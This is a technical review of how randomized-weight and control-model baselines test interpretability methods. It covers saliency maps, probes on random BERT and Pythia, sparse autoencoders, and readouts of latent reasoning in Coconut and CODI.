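Training makes a difference in the lower layers. In a trained VGG-16, another image classifier, the convolutional layers filter out much of the background, so the map shows a partial image. Replacing the trained dense layers above them with random ones hardly changed the map. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

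Sixt and colleagues found similar behavior in a wider family of methods, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but the cause was different. Many of these methods start with a relevance score at the output and pass only positive contributions back through the layers, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends towards rank one, and a rank-one matrix maps every input vector to the same direction.

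Suppose every layer multiplies by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but after three layers they become (14, 13) and (13, 14), which are nearly parallel. The network's final layer decides between the classes, but by the time its signal reaches the pixels, it can do little more than rescale the map. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one LRP variant gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel".

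Of the modified methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT did not converge, because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. When they removed the mixing, it converged too. A later study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), also found DeepLIFT sensitive to randomization, along with the methods that leave the gradient unmodified.

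### The objection about display

Before the full paper appeared, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that random and trained networks give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note on that paper that, for Integrated Gradients on MNIST, the similarity came from how the maps were compared.

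Integrated Gradients always gives zero to a pixel that matches the blank image. With a black blank image, that covers the background of a digit, nearly 80% of the pixels. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are positive and unrelated, their rank correlation is about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²),

which is 0.86 when p is one half and 0.98 when p is 0.8. So two unrelated maps could look almost perfectly correlated. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. Even that isn't real agreement, since both maps contain the same image as a factor, and the image multiplied by two sets of random numbers gives 0.42. With the signs kept, the correlation on all pixels fell to zero.

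In the full paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported correlations with and without signs. They agreed that the signed values change, but pointed out that the unsigned picture still looks much the same. Sundararajan and Taly had already conceded that people look at the picture rather than the numbers, and that the display needed more work. The two sides therefore largely agree that Integrated Gradients responds to the weights, but that someone looking at an unsigned map might not notice.

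This exchange also shows that noise alone was the wrong baseline for some of the methods. For methods that multiply by the input, a better baseline is the input multiplied by noise.

### The objection about the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could make a good method fail the comparison with a random network. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of the trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. The two maps would then agree even if the method were perfect.

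Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both. Guided Backpropagation also passed the test when the images combined digits with rectangles or circles. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the original failure may reflect the tasks more than the method, and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

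Their evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but it is hard to dismiss, and it doesn't contradict the earlier results. If a network never needs the baboon, its convolutional layers can learn to filter it out, and Nie and colleagues had found that Guided Backpropagation reflects this filtering. The cat and the dog differ from the baboon because the network needs to recognize both, and only the later layers choose between them. So Guided Backpropagation may show what a network has learned to ignore without showing why it chose one class over another.

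### The objections about randomization and similarity

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between the randomization test and a second test, in which they blurred parts of each image in the order given by a saliency map and measured how fast the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly under randomization, but they did much better than the gradient methods on the blurring test. Binder and colleagues gave two main reasons for the conflict.

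Randomizing a network from the top layer down is a null model that keeps too much of the original network. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the grass matter, so a faithful map should ignore it both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of units has activations ten times as strong as those of another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger under random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, its output scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should hardly change in that case, so the test penalizes accurate maps.

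The other reason is that the similarity measures reward noise. For matching patches A and B of two maps, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances and C is a small constant. Random noise has zero covariance with anything, so it gets close to the lowest possible similarity, which counts as the best score. Gradient maps are noisy, and part of their success may come from that.

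Binder and colleagues concluded that researchers can use the test to check whether randomization changes a map, but should not use it to rank methods by the size of the change. I think this is right. But their blurring test is weaker support for Guided Backpropagation than it may appear, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and blurring its outline would probably hurt any classifier's performance. Scoring an edge detector on the same test would show how much of Guided Backpropagation's advantage comes from outlines alone.

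### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two revised versions of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, randomizes the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise. Gradient methods did worse under it, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise seems to explain about a tenth of the gap.

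Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and randomizes the whole network at once. It sorts a map's values into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and reports

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained).

This version of the test assumes that a map of a random network should be less orderly than a map of a trained one. None of the ten methods reached the entropy of a random map even after full randomization, and none was consistently the best across four combinations of network and dataset. The test's histogram ignores where the values are, so a map whose high values moved from a bird to the sky could score zero, the same as a map that hadn't changed.

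### Where the dispute stands

Yona and Greenfeld, and Binder and colleagues, criticize the randomization tests but accept that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026), a review, calls both tests necessary but not sufficient, which fairly summarizes the current position. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists weight randomization among its tests of fidelity and extends it to any kind of explanation with a suitable similarity measure.

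Researchers still use the test on new methods. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can look like the output of an edge detector, so the paper reran its whole procedure on fully randomized networks for 100 images. The regions selected before and after randomization overlapped by only about 4%, which makes edge detection an unlikely explanation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' criticisms and uses the test as one diagnostic among several. After the paper randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, the maps from SplitLRP, one of its methods, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps.

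Researchers have not settled what a failing method is good for. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps show the input information a network uses in its decision, and that it was a mistake to read them as importance scores. That would make the maps useful for some purposes, but it abandons the claim that they measure importance, which made them popular.

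### Lessons for decoded reasoning

Carmen's 30, 40 and 70 are convincing in much the same way as the drawing of the bird, because the reader already knows the solution and sees it appear where expected. Random networks also produced convincing drawings, so looking like sensible reasoning should not count in a decoded trace's favor.

A failed check counts against a method only for a particular purpose. Guided Backpropagation cannot explain why a network preferred "cat" to "dog", but it may still show which parts of the image got through the lower layers. Similarly, if a readout found Carmen's 30 equally well in a network with random weights, it would not be evidence that training had taught the model to multiply, though it might still be a good way to recover the question from the activations. Researchers have compared trained and random language models using probes and sparse autoencoders,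 with mixed results.

Passing the randomization test shows even less than failing it. GradCAM's maps change when the weights are randomized, but that doesn't mean they mark the pixels that mattered. Similarly, a readout of latent reasoning could depend heavily on a model's weights and still describe its computation wrongly.

A large advantage of decoded arithmetic over saliency maps is that it has a right answer. The saliency tests could only measure whether a map had changed, so random noise would score very well. A readout that returned random numbers for Carmen's puzzle would almost never give 30 and 40, so researchers can directly compare accuracy on trained and random networks. However, Bailey's problem showed that the model does not always compute the right answer.

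## Randomized weights in language models

Random image classifiers can produce convincing saliency maps because information about the photograph survives passing through the random weights. Text survives in a similar way in a random transformer. A random GPT-2 cannot answer Carmen's question, but its hidden states still hold most of the question, and a probe may find 30 in them. Researchers therefore run the same readout on trained and randomized versions of a language model, and some well-known results look much weaker in this comparison.

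### How text survives random weights

Each transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state it received. If e is a token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and fₗ is what layer l adds, then the hidden state after L layers is

h = e + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L.

With random weights, the added terms are arbitrary functions of the input, but the sum still includes the token embedding e. The embeddings can be random too. Two random vectors of 768 numbers, the width of GPT-2 Small, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so tens of thousands of tokens can have random embeddings that are easy to tell apart.

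Random matrices also roughly preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). Suppose x is the difference between two inputs, and R is a random matrix with k rows whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/k. Each entry of Rx is then Gaussian with variance ‖x‖²/k, so ‖Rx‖² equals ‖x‖² on average, with a relative standard deviation of √(2/k). For k = 768 that is about 5%. A thousand prompts form almost half a million pairs, and the chance that any squared distance changes by more than 35% is below 2%. Prompts that were easy to separate before the projection mostly remain so.

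Many probing experiments average the hidden states over a text. With random embeddings, the average embedding is a random projection of the text's word counts, so a probe trained on it is close to a word-count classifier. Attention adds some context. Freshly initialized attention weights are small, so each position draws almost equally on every position it can attend to, and the end of Carmen's question receives roughly an average of the whole question. The random perceptrons also mix each number with its position, which may help a probe tell which number came where. A linear classifier can multiply two numbers if it can locate them, so it could find 30 in a network that never learned to multiply.

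### What each randomization leaves in place

| Randomization | What stays intact | What a drop in the readout's score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization of every weight | Architecture, tokenizer, identity of each token | The result depends on training |
| New Gaussian weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Also the typical size of the weights | It depends on more than the weights' scale |
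| Trained weights shuffled within each matrix | Also the exact set of values, including rare large ones | It depends on how the weights are arranged |
| New weights in the layers, with trained embeddings | What training taught about single tokens | It depends on the layers |
| New weights in one layer | The rest of the trained network | It depends on that layer |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles | The readout relies on particular directions |

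Whether to randomize the embeddings matters for arithmetic because trained embeddings of number tokens may already reflect how large the numbers are. A researcher who randomizes them along with everything else credits the layers with information that a lookup table could supply.

Some of these null models take hardly any compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that rotating the activations or redrawing one block needs no retraining and at most a forward pass. However, rotation is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction and score exactly as before. Rotation is more informative for the logit lens, because the output matrix no longer lines up with the rotated hidden states.

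### Refitting the readout

Each random network needs its own probe, because different networks hold the same information along unrelated directions. The probe's regularization also needs retuning, because activations in a random network may be much larger or smaller than those in the trained one.

Refitting a sparse autoencoder means training a new dictionary and writing new explanations of its features. A verbalizer would need retraining on the random network's activations. That takes a lot of compute, but an unmodified verbalizer would fail simply because it has never seen such activations.

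The logit lens has no parameters to refit, so it is hard to test fairly against a randomized network. With a random output matrix, it returns random tokens. If the researcher keeps GPT-2's trained embeddings, it will probably return the input token at that position, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output. The trained model easily outperforms both baselines. A fairer comparison would fit a linear map from hidden states to numbers, separately for each network.

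Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search for gold traces would also need changes, because a random network answers almost nothing correctly and would nearly always fail the search's check at the answer position. Dropping that check and searching only for the intermediate numbers would make the comparison meaningful.

### Probes on random BERT and Pythia

In their simplest demonstration, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film reviews through a fully random BERT. Several principal components of its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these weak correlations. A harder case is a probe that clearly beats guessing but does no better than it would on a random network.

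They looked for such cases in three tasks, each with 20 randomized networks. A revised version used 100 and reached the same conclusions. For every layer, they trained a probe on the real model and on each randomized one, then calculated p with the formula that adds 1.

| Task | Model | Weights randomized | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | None |
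| Parts of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers only |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Layers, not embeddings | Late layers |

In the sentiment task, the probe did much better than random guessing on every layer of the trained BERT. It also did well on the random networks, presumably because words like "awful" indicate the sentiment and are still detectable after averaging. So the probe's accuracy is not evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

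It also isn't evidence that BERT failed to learn it. The probes had 768 inputs and about 900 training sentences, and linear probes can be very noisy at that ratio. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, and more sentences might have revealed a difference.

For parts of speech, a network that only preserves each word's identity gets most tags right, because most words nearly always have the same tag. BERT's middle layers scored higher. These conclusions treat each layer separately, and even the revised version used too few null draws for a Bonferroni correction over twelve layers. Comparing BERT's best layer with the best layer of each random network would also be useful.

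The coordinates experiment repeated one by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had probed language models for signs of a world model. The probe predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations on its name. Its score is R², the share of the variation in coordinates that it explains. R² was about 0.45 on the embeddings alone. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38, so they kept most of the information. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones at first, but by the end of the network they were about 25 standard deviations ahead.

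That figure is so large because random networks that share the same embeddings score very much alike. R² cannot exceed 1, so the lead was at most 0.62 and the random networks' standard deviation at most about 0.025. The late layers seem to organize places better than the embeddings, but the embeddings supply much of the map. This conclusion was possible only because the null model kept the embeddings. If the null model had randomized them too, the whole 0.45 would have counted towards the trained network's lead.

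### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe at least has labels to check against. The features of a sparse autoencoder have none, so researchers usually judge them by how well a language model can explain them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this practice on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they studied and each version of the model, and scored 100 features from each as follows:

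1. Collect passages that activate the feature.
2. Ask Llama 3.1 70B to explain what those passages have in common.
3. Mark tokens in further passages, some that really activated the feature and some that didn't.
4. Give the model its explanation and ask which passages have the right tokens marked.

The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

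| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Explanation scores | Example of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Economic development and growth |
| New layers, trained embeddings | Overlap with trained | The word "tasks" |
| All weights redrawn at trained scale | Overlap with trained | "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving and Tony Stark |
| Fresh initialization | Overlap with trained | "trainers", whether coaches, machines or shoes |
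| Trained, but new random embeddings at every occurrence of a token | Near chance | Scattered function words |

The paper also publishes a few individual features. The ten from layers 0 to 16 of each version have an average score of 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the model with new layers and trained embeddings, and 0.51 for the model with noise as input. Ten features are too few to measure the gap between the first two precisely, but both averages are clearly far from chance.

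The explanations of the random networks' features are often correct. A feature that fires only on "trainers" is easy to describe, and the description predicts its behavior well. But the feature fires equally whether the word means tennis coaches or running shoes, so it detects a token rather than a concept.

Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature over tokens,

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

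where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. H is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and grows as the activation spreads. In the trained models it rose with depth, while in the randomized ones it stayed low. Features that responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations appeared only in the trained model. The average score had hidden them among the single-token features.

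The reason an autoencoder finds so much structure in random networks is less certain. The input may already be a sparse combination of features, x = Dz + noise, where z has only a few nonzero entries. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W·noise, which is still a sparse combination, with new directions. Alternatively, the random layers may create the sparsity. In small simulations, the outputs of a random two-layer network looked almost as sparse for Gaussian inputs as for inputs built from sparse features. Heap and colleagues found support for both explanations and didn't decide between them.

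They also found that random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and that the gap narrowed in the larger models. This fits an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in which explanation scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

### Randomizing the readout

One can also keep the trained network and randomize the readout. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation x as

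x̂ = W_dec f(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec,

where f sets most entries to zero. The encoder W_enc determines when each feature fires, and the decoder W_dec contains the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of this machinery at random values. In one version the decoder kept its initial random directions, and in another the encoder did. A "soft-frozen" decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

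They trained all of these on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features each.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Interpretability here is how accurately GPT-4o-mini predicts, from a description of a feature, whether a passage activates it. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well that feature classifies new examples. Causal editing transfers some feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

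The near-ties are striking, but the soft-frozen decoder, which produced the 0.79 and the 0.73, is only partly random. If a direction keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, training can still determine 36% of its squared length. Gemma's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions. Among 73,728 random directions in that space, the one closest to a given target typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to it. Training under the soft constraint can raise that to about 0.68, so a soft-frozen autoencoder can come fairly close to any target feature.

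Fully freezing the decoder or encoder worsens results on some measures. With a frozen decoder, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and causal editing to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions evidently helps with both. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

Sparse probing is the exception. In one setting, the fully frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large enough dictionary will contain some feature that fits almost any concept by chance. This is the familiar problem of searching many places and reporting the best result. The random autoencoder is a good null model for this problem because it has as many features to search as the trained one.

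They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four standard autoencoder designs all reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data.

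Gemma itself was fully trained, so these experiments are not evidence that its activations lack information. Passages with similar meanings have similar activations, so even a random direction may pick out a coherent group of passages.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

Neither team concludes that sparse autoencoders are useless. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders can capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and suggest that the features of a random network may accurately describe the little that the network does, which is mostly to pass its input along.

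Some comparisons favor autoencoders. Karvonen and others found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language differs because single words are rare and already carry meaning, so a feature that detects one word looks like a concept. In chess, no single token represents a concept such as a fork.

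An average over randomly chosen features is also weak evidence about any particular feature. Lindsey and colleagues tested the Texas features by suppressing them and observing that the answer changed, rather than relying on an average explanation score. But interventions also need controls, because some causal methods can find explanations even in random networks.

Flaws in the benchmarks may explain some of the ties. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard suite and found two of its measures unfit for use, though neither appears in the table above. Scores on the other measures varied considerably when rerun with new random seeds and were poor at distinguishing between autoencoders. When two autoencoders tie on a noisy benchmark, the score cannot support a claim that the trained one has found real features, but the tie is also not evidence that the two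 are equally good.

Single-token features are easy to control for in Carmen's problem because the number 30 never appears in her question. A feature that detects only the written token "30" should therefore not activate while the model processes the question. If a feature for 30 activates at the second latent thought, and nothing comparable happens in random networks, it is responding to something other than the text.

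### Look-ahead in chess and a reader of weights

Chess offers a case closer to reasoning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) probed the network of the chess program Leela, which can choose a move without explicit search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, their probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, far better than the same kind of probe on a randomly initialized network. The random network helps estimate how many future moves can be guessed from the board. But the trained network's lead could come from anything the network learned about good moves, including patterns that make a later move likely without look-ahead. Their interventions on the network are better evidence of look-ahead than the probe.

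*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, November 2026) applied the same control to a different kind of readout. Kundu printed the weights of small networks as text and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 what each network had learned to do. The prompt always allowed the answer that the weights were untrained. Ten of the networks were untrained, and Claude identified all ten.

This perfect score was weak evidence that Claude could identify a network's task. Four of the trained networks played simple control games, and Kundu had given them all the same number of inputs and outputs so that their shape wouldn't reveal the game. That shape happened to match a game called LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, though only seven of the 28 involved a network trained on it. It still recognized all three untrained networks of the same shape.

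Claude's explanations show that it could tell a trained network from an untrained one without knowing what the trained one did. In several cases it recognized the range of values that PyTorch uses for new weights, and in one it noticed that every bias was exactly zero. Drawing the random weights at the same scale as the trained ones, or shuffling the trained weights within each matrix, would have removed these clues and made the control much harder to pass.

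Claude did better with four Atari games, naming the right one in 14 of 20 attempts. It found the inputs with unusually large weights and matched some of them to memory addresses it remembered from the original consoles. The evidence that it was reading something from the weights is that it could tell trained networks apart, an ability the untrained controls could not test.

### How much a pass is worth

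If a probe does no better on the trained network than on one with random weights, that weakens any claim that training taught the model to multiply, but it doesn't show that the model can't multiply. When the probe is right 99% of the time on both networks, the trained one has almost no room to do better, and a weaker probe or a harder problem might reveal a difference.

Passing this test is much less impressive, because a random transformer cannot do the task. It lacks the trained model's grasp of grammar, numbers and word problems as well as its arithmetic. A model that had learned only which numbers tend to occur together in school exercises would also beat it. The more a model has learned, the more easily any readout can pass, whether or not it has found reasoning.

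A partly trained checkpoint is a more demanding comparison. Méloux and colleagues include such checkpoints in their list of null models, and Pythia's are public. The researcher would choose one that processes word problems competently but still gets nearly all the multiplications wrong. If 30 is just as easy to find in that checkpoint, the readout is probably detecting the question's numbers or doing the arithmetic itself. For Coconut, even this comparison can't show whether the 30 depends on feeding latent thoughts back, because an early checkpoint has had less training with both written equations and the feedback.

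## Control models trained without the claimed mechanism

A control model is trained almost identically to the model under study but lacks the claimed mechanism. To test whether Coconut's result of 30 depends on feeding latent thoughts back into the model, a researcher can train another GPT-2 on the same problems, with the same number of extra positions before the answer but no feedback. This control also learns grammar, numbers and some arithmetic, so it is a much stricter comparison than a random network.

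Bayes' rule shows how much the comparison matters. For the claim that feedback produces the answers,

odds after seeing a pattern = odds before × P(pattern | claim true) / P(pattern | claim false).

The denominator of the likelihood ratio should be how often a competent model without feedback shows the pattern. Using a random network instead makes the denominator look tiny, because a random network hardly ever gives 30 under the logit lens. If a competent model without feedback shows the pattern as often as a model with feedback, the ratio is 1 and the pattern is no evidence either way.

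### Breadth-first search and the scratchpad

The claim about search is based on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues built for Coconut. Each puzzle lists statements such as "Every lempus is a rorpus" and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The statements form a graph with many dead ends, and the right answer lies three to six steps from the start.

To examine the search, the researchers stopped the latent thoughts early, made the model write out the remaining steps, and recorded the probability of each possible next node. In a puzzle about Alex, who has four immediate categories, "lempus" had the highest probability after one thought, at 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different category, "grimpus". The model had apparently kept several branches open and then narrowed them, as in breadth-first search, which examines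 every node at one distance before moving further out. Across the test set, the probabilities were also more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

Shen and colleagues argued that CODI uses its latent thoughts as a scratchpad for arithmetic. They decoded correct intermediate results from the thoughts with the logit lens, and found that a thought often attended to the numbers needed for its result. These results alternated with thoughts that decoded to nothing meaningful, perhaps because each calculation takes more than one pass. They also trained GPT-2 to write out only the kind of intermediate results they had decoded. It reached 34.0% accuracy, or 35.7% with operators included, compared with 43.7% for CODI, so the decoded numbers probably don't capture everything CODI does.

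Hao and colleagues had already trained several variants of Coconut, and their accuracies contained a warning about the search claim.

| Model | GSM8k (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Pause tokens in place of thoughts, same curriculum | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| No thoughts, same curriculum | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Latent thoughts, no curriculum | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Trained on bare answers | 16.5 | 76.7 |

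Nearly all of Coconut's gain on ProsQA comes from the curriculum, which gradually removes written steps during training. A model trained with latent thoughts but without the curriculum does no better than one trained to answer directly. "Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" notes that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on such tasks, but it reports the search pattern only for Coconut.

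### The search pattern without feedback

Aswal and colleagues looked for both patterns in a set of controls. Their pause control keeps Coconut's format and curriculum but puts a learned vector at each thought position, so it can process all the positions in one forward pass. A second control keeps Coconut's feedback but changes the curriculum by drawing 30% of its training steps from stages other than the current one. They also inserted thought positions into two models trained without them, a plain GPT-2 and a GPT-2 that had learned to write out its steps.

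To test the search claim, they stopped each model after k thoughts, added the word "Every", and calculated the probability of each node k steps from the start by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its name. In the table, spread is the entropy of the probabilities across these candidates, divided by its maximum. It is 1 when all candidates are equally likely and 0 when one has all the probability. The other columns show how often the most probable candidate was correct.

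| Thoughts | Spread: Coconut | Spread: pause | Spread: mixed-stage | Top correct: Coconut (%) | Top correct: pause (%) | Top correct: mixed-stage (%) | Top correct: plain GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 65 | 65 | 91 | 69 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 63 | 72 | 89 | 56 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 85 | 89 | 87 | 51 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 93 | 97 | 71 | 58 |

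The pause control has no feedback, yet it shows the same narrowing as Coconut. Mixed-stage Coconut has feedback but shows nearly the opposite pattern, with its best guesses at the start. The narrowing is therefore more closely associated with the curriculum than with the feedback mechanism.

The early rows are somewhat suspect. After one thought, Coconut and the pause control both gave the candidates a total probability of 0.00 to two decimal places, so the spread only shows how a negligible amount of probability was divided. Mixed-stage Coconut gave them 0.97. A likely reason is that by the end of training, Coconut only writes an answer after all its thoughts, while the mixed-stage version still sometimes has to stop early and write the remaining steps. This probe may partly measure whether a model can still do that. Coconut's 65% rate of picking a correct candidate after one thought is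 also unimpressive, since the plain GPT-2 does so 69% of the time.

The comparison stops at four thoughts because only 26 test puzzles have a fifth step. On Llama-3.2-1B, the pause control again reproduced the narrowing, arguably more clearly than Coconut did. Mixed-stage Coconut no longer reversed the pattern, so the effect of disturbing the curriculum seems to vary between models.

### The scratchpad without feedback

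For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues decoded each thought with the logit lens and counted a hit if a decoded token matched any intermediate result in the gold trace. The hit rates below are averages over the seven thought positions.

| Model | GPT-2 accuracy (%) | GPT-2 hits (%) | Llama accuracy (%) | Llama hits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7.7 | 30.7 |
| Trained to write its steps | 41.9 | 28.2 | 53.3 | 27.4 |
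| Pause control | 26.4 | 62.1 | 26.8 | 58.2 |
| Coconut | 35.7 | 45.4 | 33.2 | 72.5 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 30.8 | 42.1 | 51.7 | 9.0 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 41.5 | 44.6 | 30.2 |

On GPT-2, the pause control's average hit rate is more than 20 points higher than CODI's, though the control solves far fewer problems. CODI's hit rate alternates between 70–75% at four positions and about 0.5% at the other three, while the pause control's stays between 59% and 66% throughout. Where CODI's thoughts decode to numbers, its hit rate is 9 to 12 points above the pause control's. The control's overall lead therefore mostly reflects the positions where CODI's thoughts don't decode to numbers, which Shen and colleagues had already described.

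The alternation appears in Coconut as well as CODI. It also appears in the GPT-2 that only learned to write its steps, which has hit rates of 52%, 7%, 41% and 10% at the first four positions. When Shen and colleagues kept the feedback but trained the student against a fixed teacher, without teaching the student itself to write out solutions, its thoughts no longer decoded to anything meaningful. These results suggest that the decoded numbers appear largely because the model has learned to write equations.

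Aswal and colleagues also checked whether the nth thought contains the nth step's result. CODI's match rate fell from 64% at the first position to 15% at the third and 3% at the fifth, which they take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. This test is too strict, because CODI leaves gaps between results and Coconut's arithmetic training assigns two positions to each step. In Carmen's puzzle, the second product, 40, appears at the fifth position, which would count as a failure even though the results come in the right order. Few problems also have a fifth step to match.

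The Llama results show even more clearly that decodability does not track performance. Mixed-stage Coconut has the lowest hit rate, 9.0%, and the best accuracy of any model with thought positions. Coconut has the highest hit rate but solves only a third of the problems. Its thoughts tend to repeat the same numbers, so one match can count seven times. CODI's regular alternation disappears, and its hit rate is no better than plain Llama's. Plain Llama's 31% hit rate suggests that hits are fairly easy to get on Llama, and a borrowed-trace baseline would measure how easy.

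### Stopping the thoughts early

A pattern in the latent thoughts can explain an answer only if the answer depends on those thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested for this dependence by ending latent mode after zero to five thoughts instead of six. For each problem, they found the point after which more thoughts didn't change the answer.

On ProsQA, Coconut's answer was settled before the first thought in essentially every case, on both GPT-2 and Llama. CODI needed at most 4% of its thoughts on average to settle on its answer. Guessing between the two categories would match the full run's answer only half the time, so chance doesn't explain this near-perfect agreement. Models that wrote out their reasoning steps needed 75% to 98% of them. The latent models gave similar results on PrOntoQA, a simpler logic dataset.

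In arithmetic, by contrast, GPT-2's answers settled after an average of 69% of Coconut's thoughts and 54% of CODI's, or roughly four and three of the six. On Llama, the figures were 23% and 38%. Because of this difference, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for gold traces only in arithmetic.

If Coconut gives the same answers without any thoughts, a search in those thoughts cannot explain its accuracy on ProsQA. A model might still search while it reads the question, or in its thoughts when it has them.

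### One model, three ways to answer

Coconut did much better on ProsQA than a model trained to answer directly, but Coconut had also learned from written solutions, while the direct model had seen only questions and answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed this difference with a method from Cywiński and colleagues. They trained each model to answer in three modes (directly, after written steps, or after latent thoughts). They added the losses for all three and used special tokens to select the mode. The direct and latent answers being compared then come from the same weights, trained on the same data.

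| Task and model | Direct, separate models (%) | Latent, separate models (%) | Direct, three-mode (%) | Latent, three-mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA, Coconut on GPT-2 | 76.0 | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| ProsQA, CODI on GPT-2 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| ProsQA, Coconut on Llama | 87.8 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
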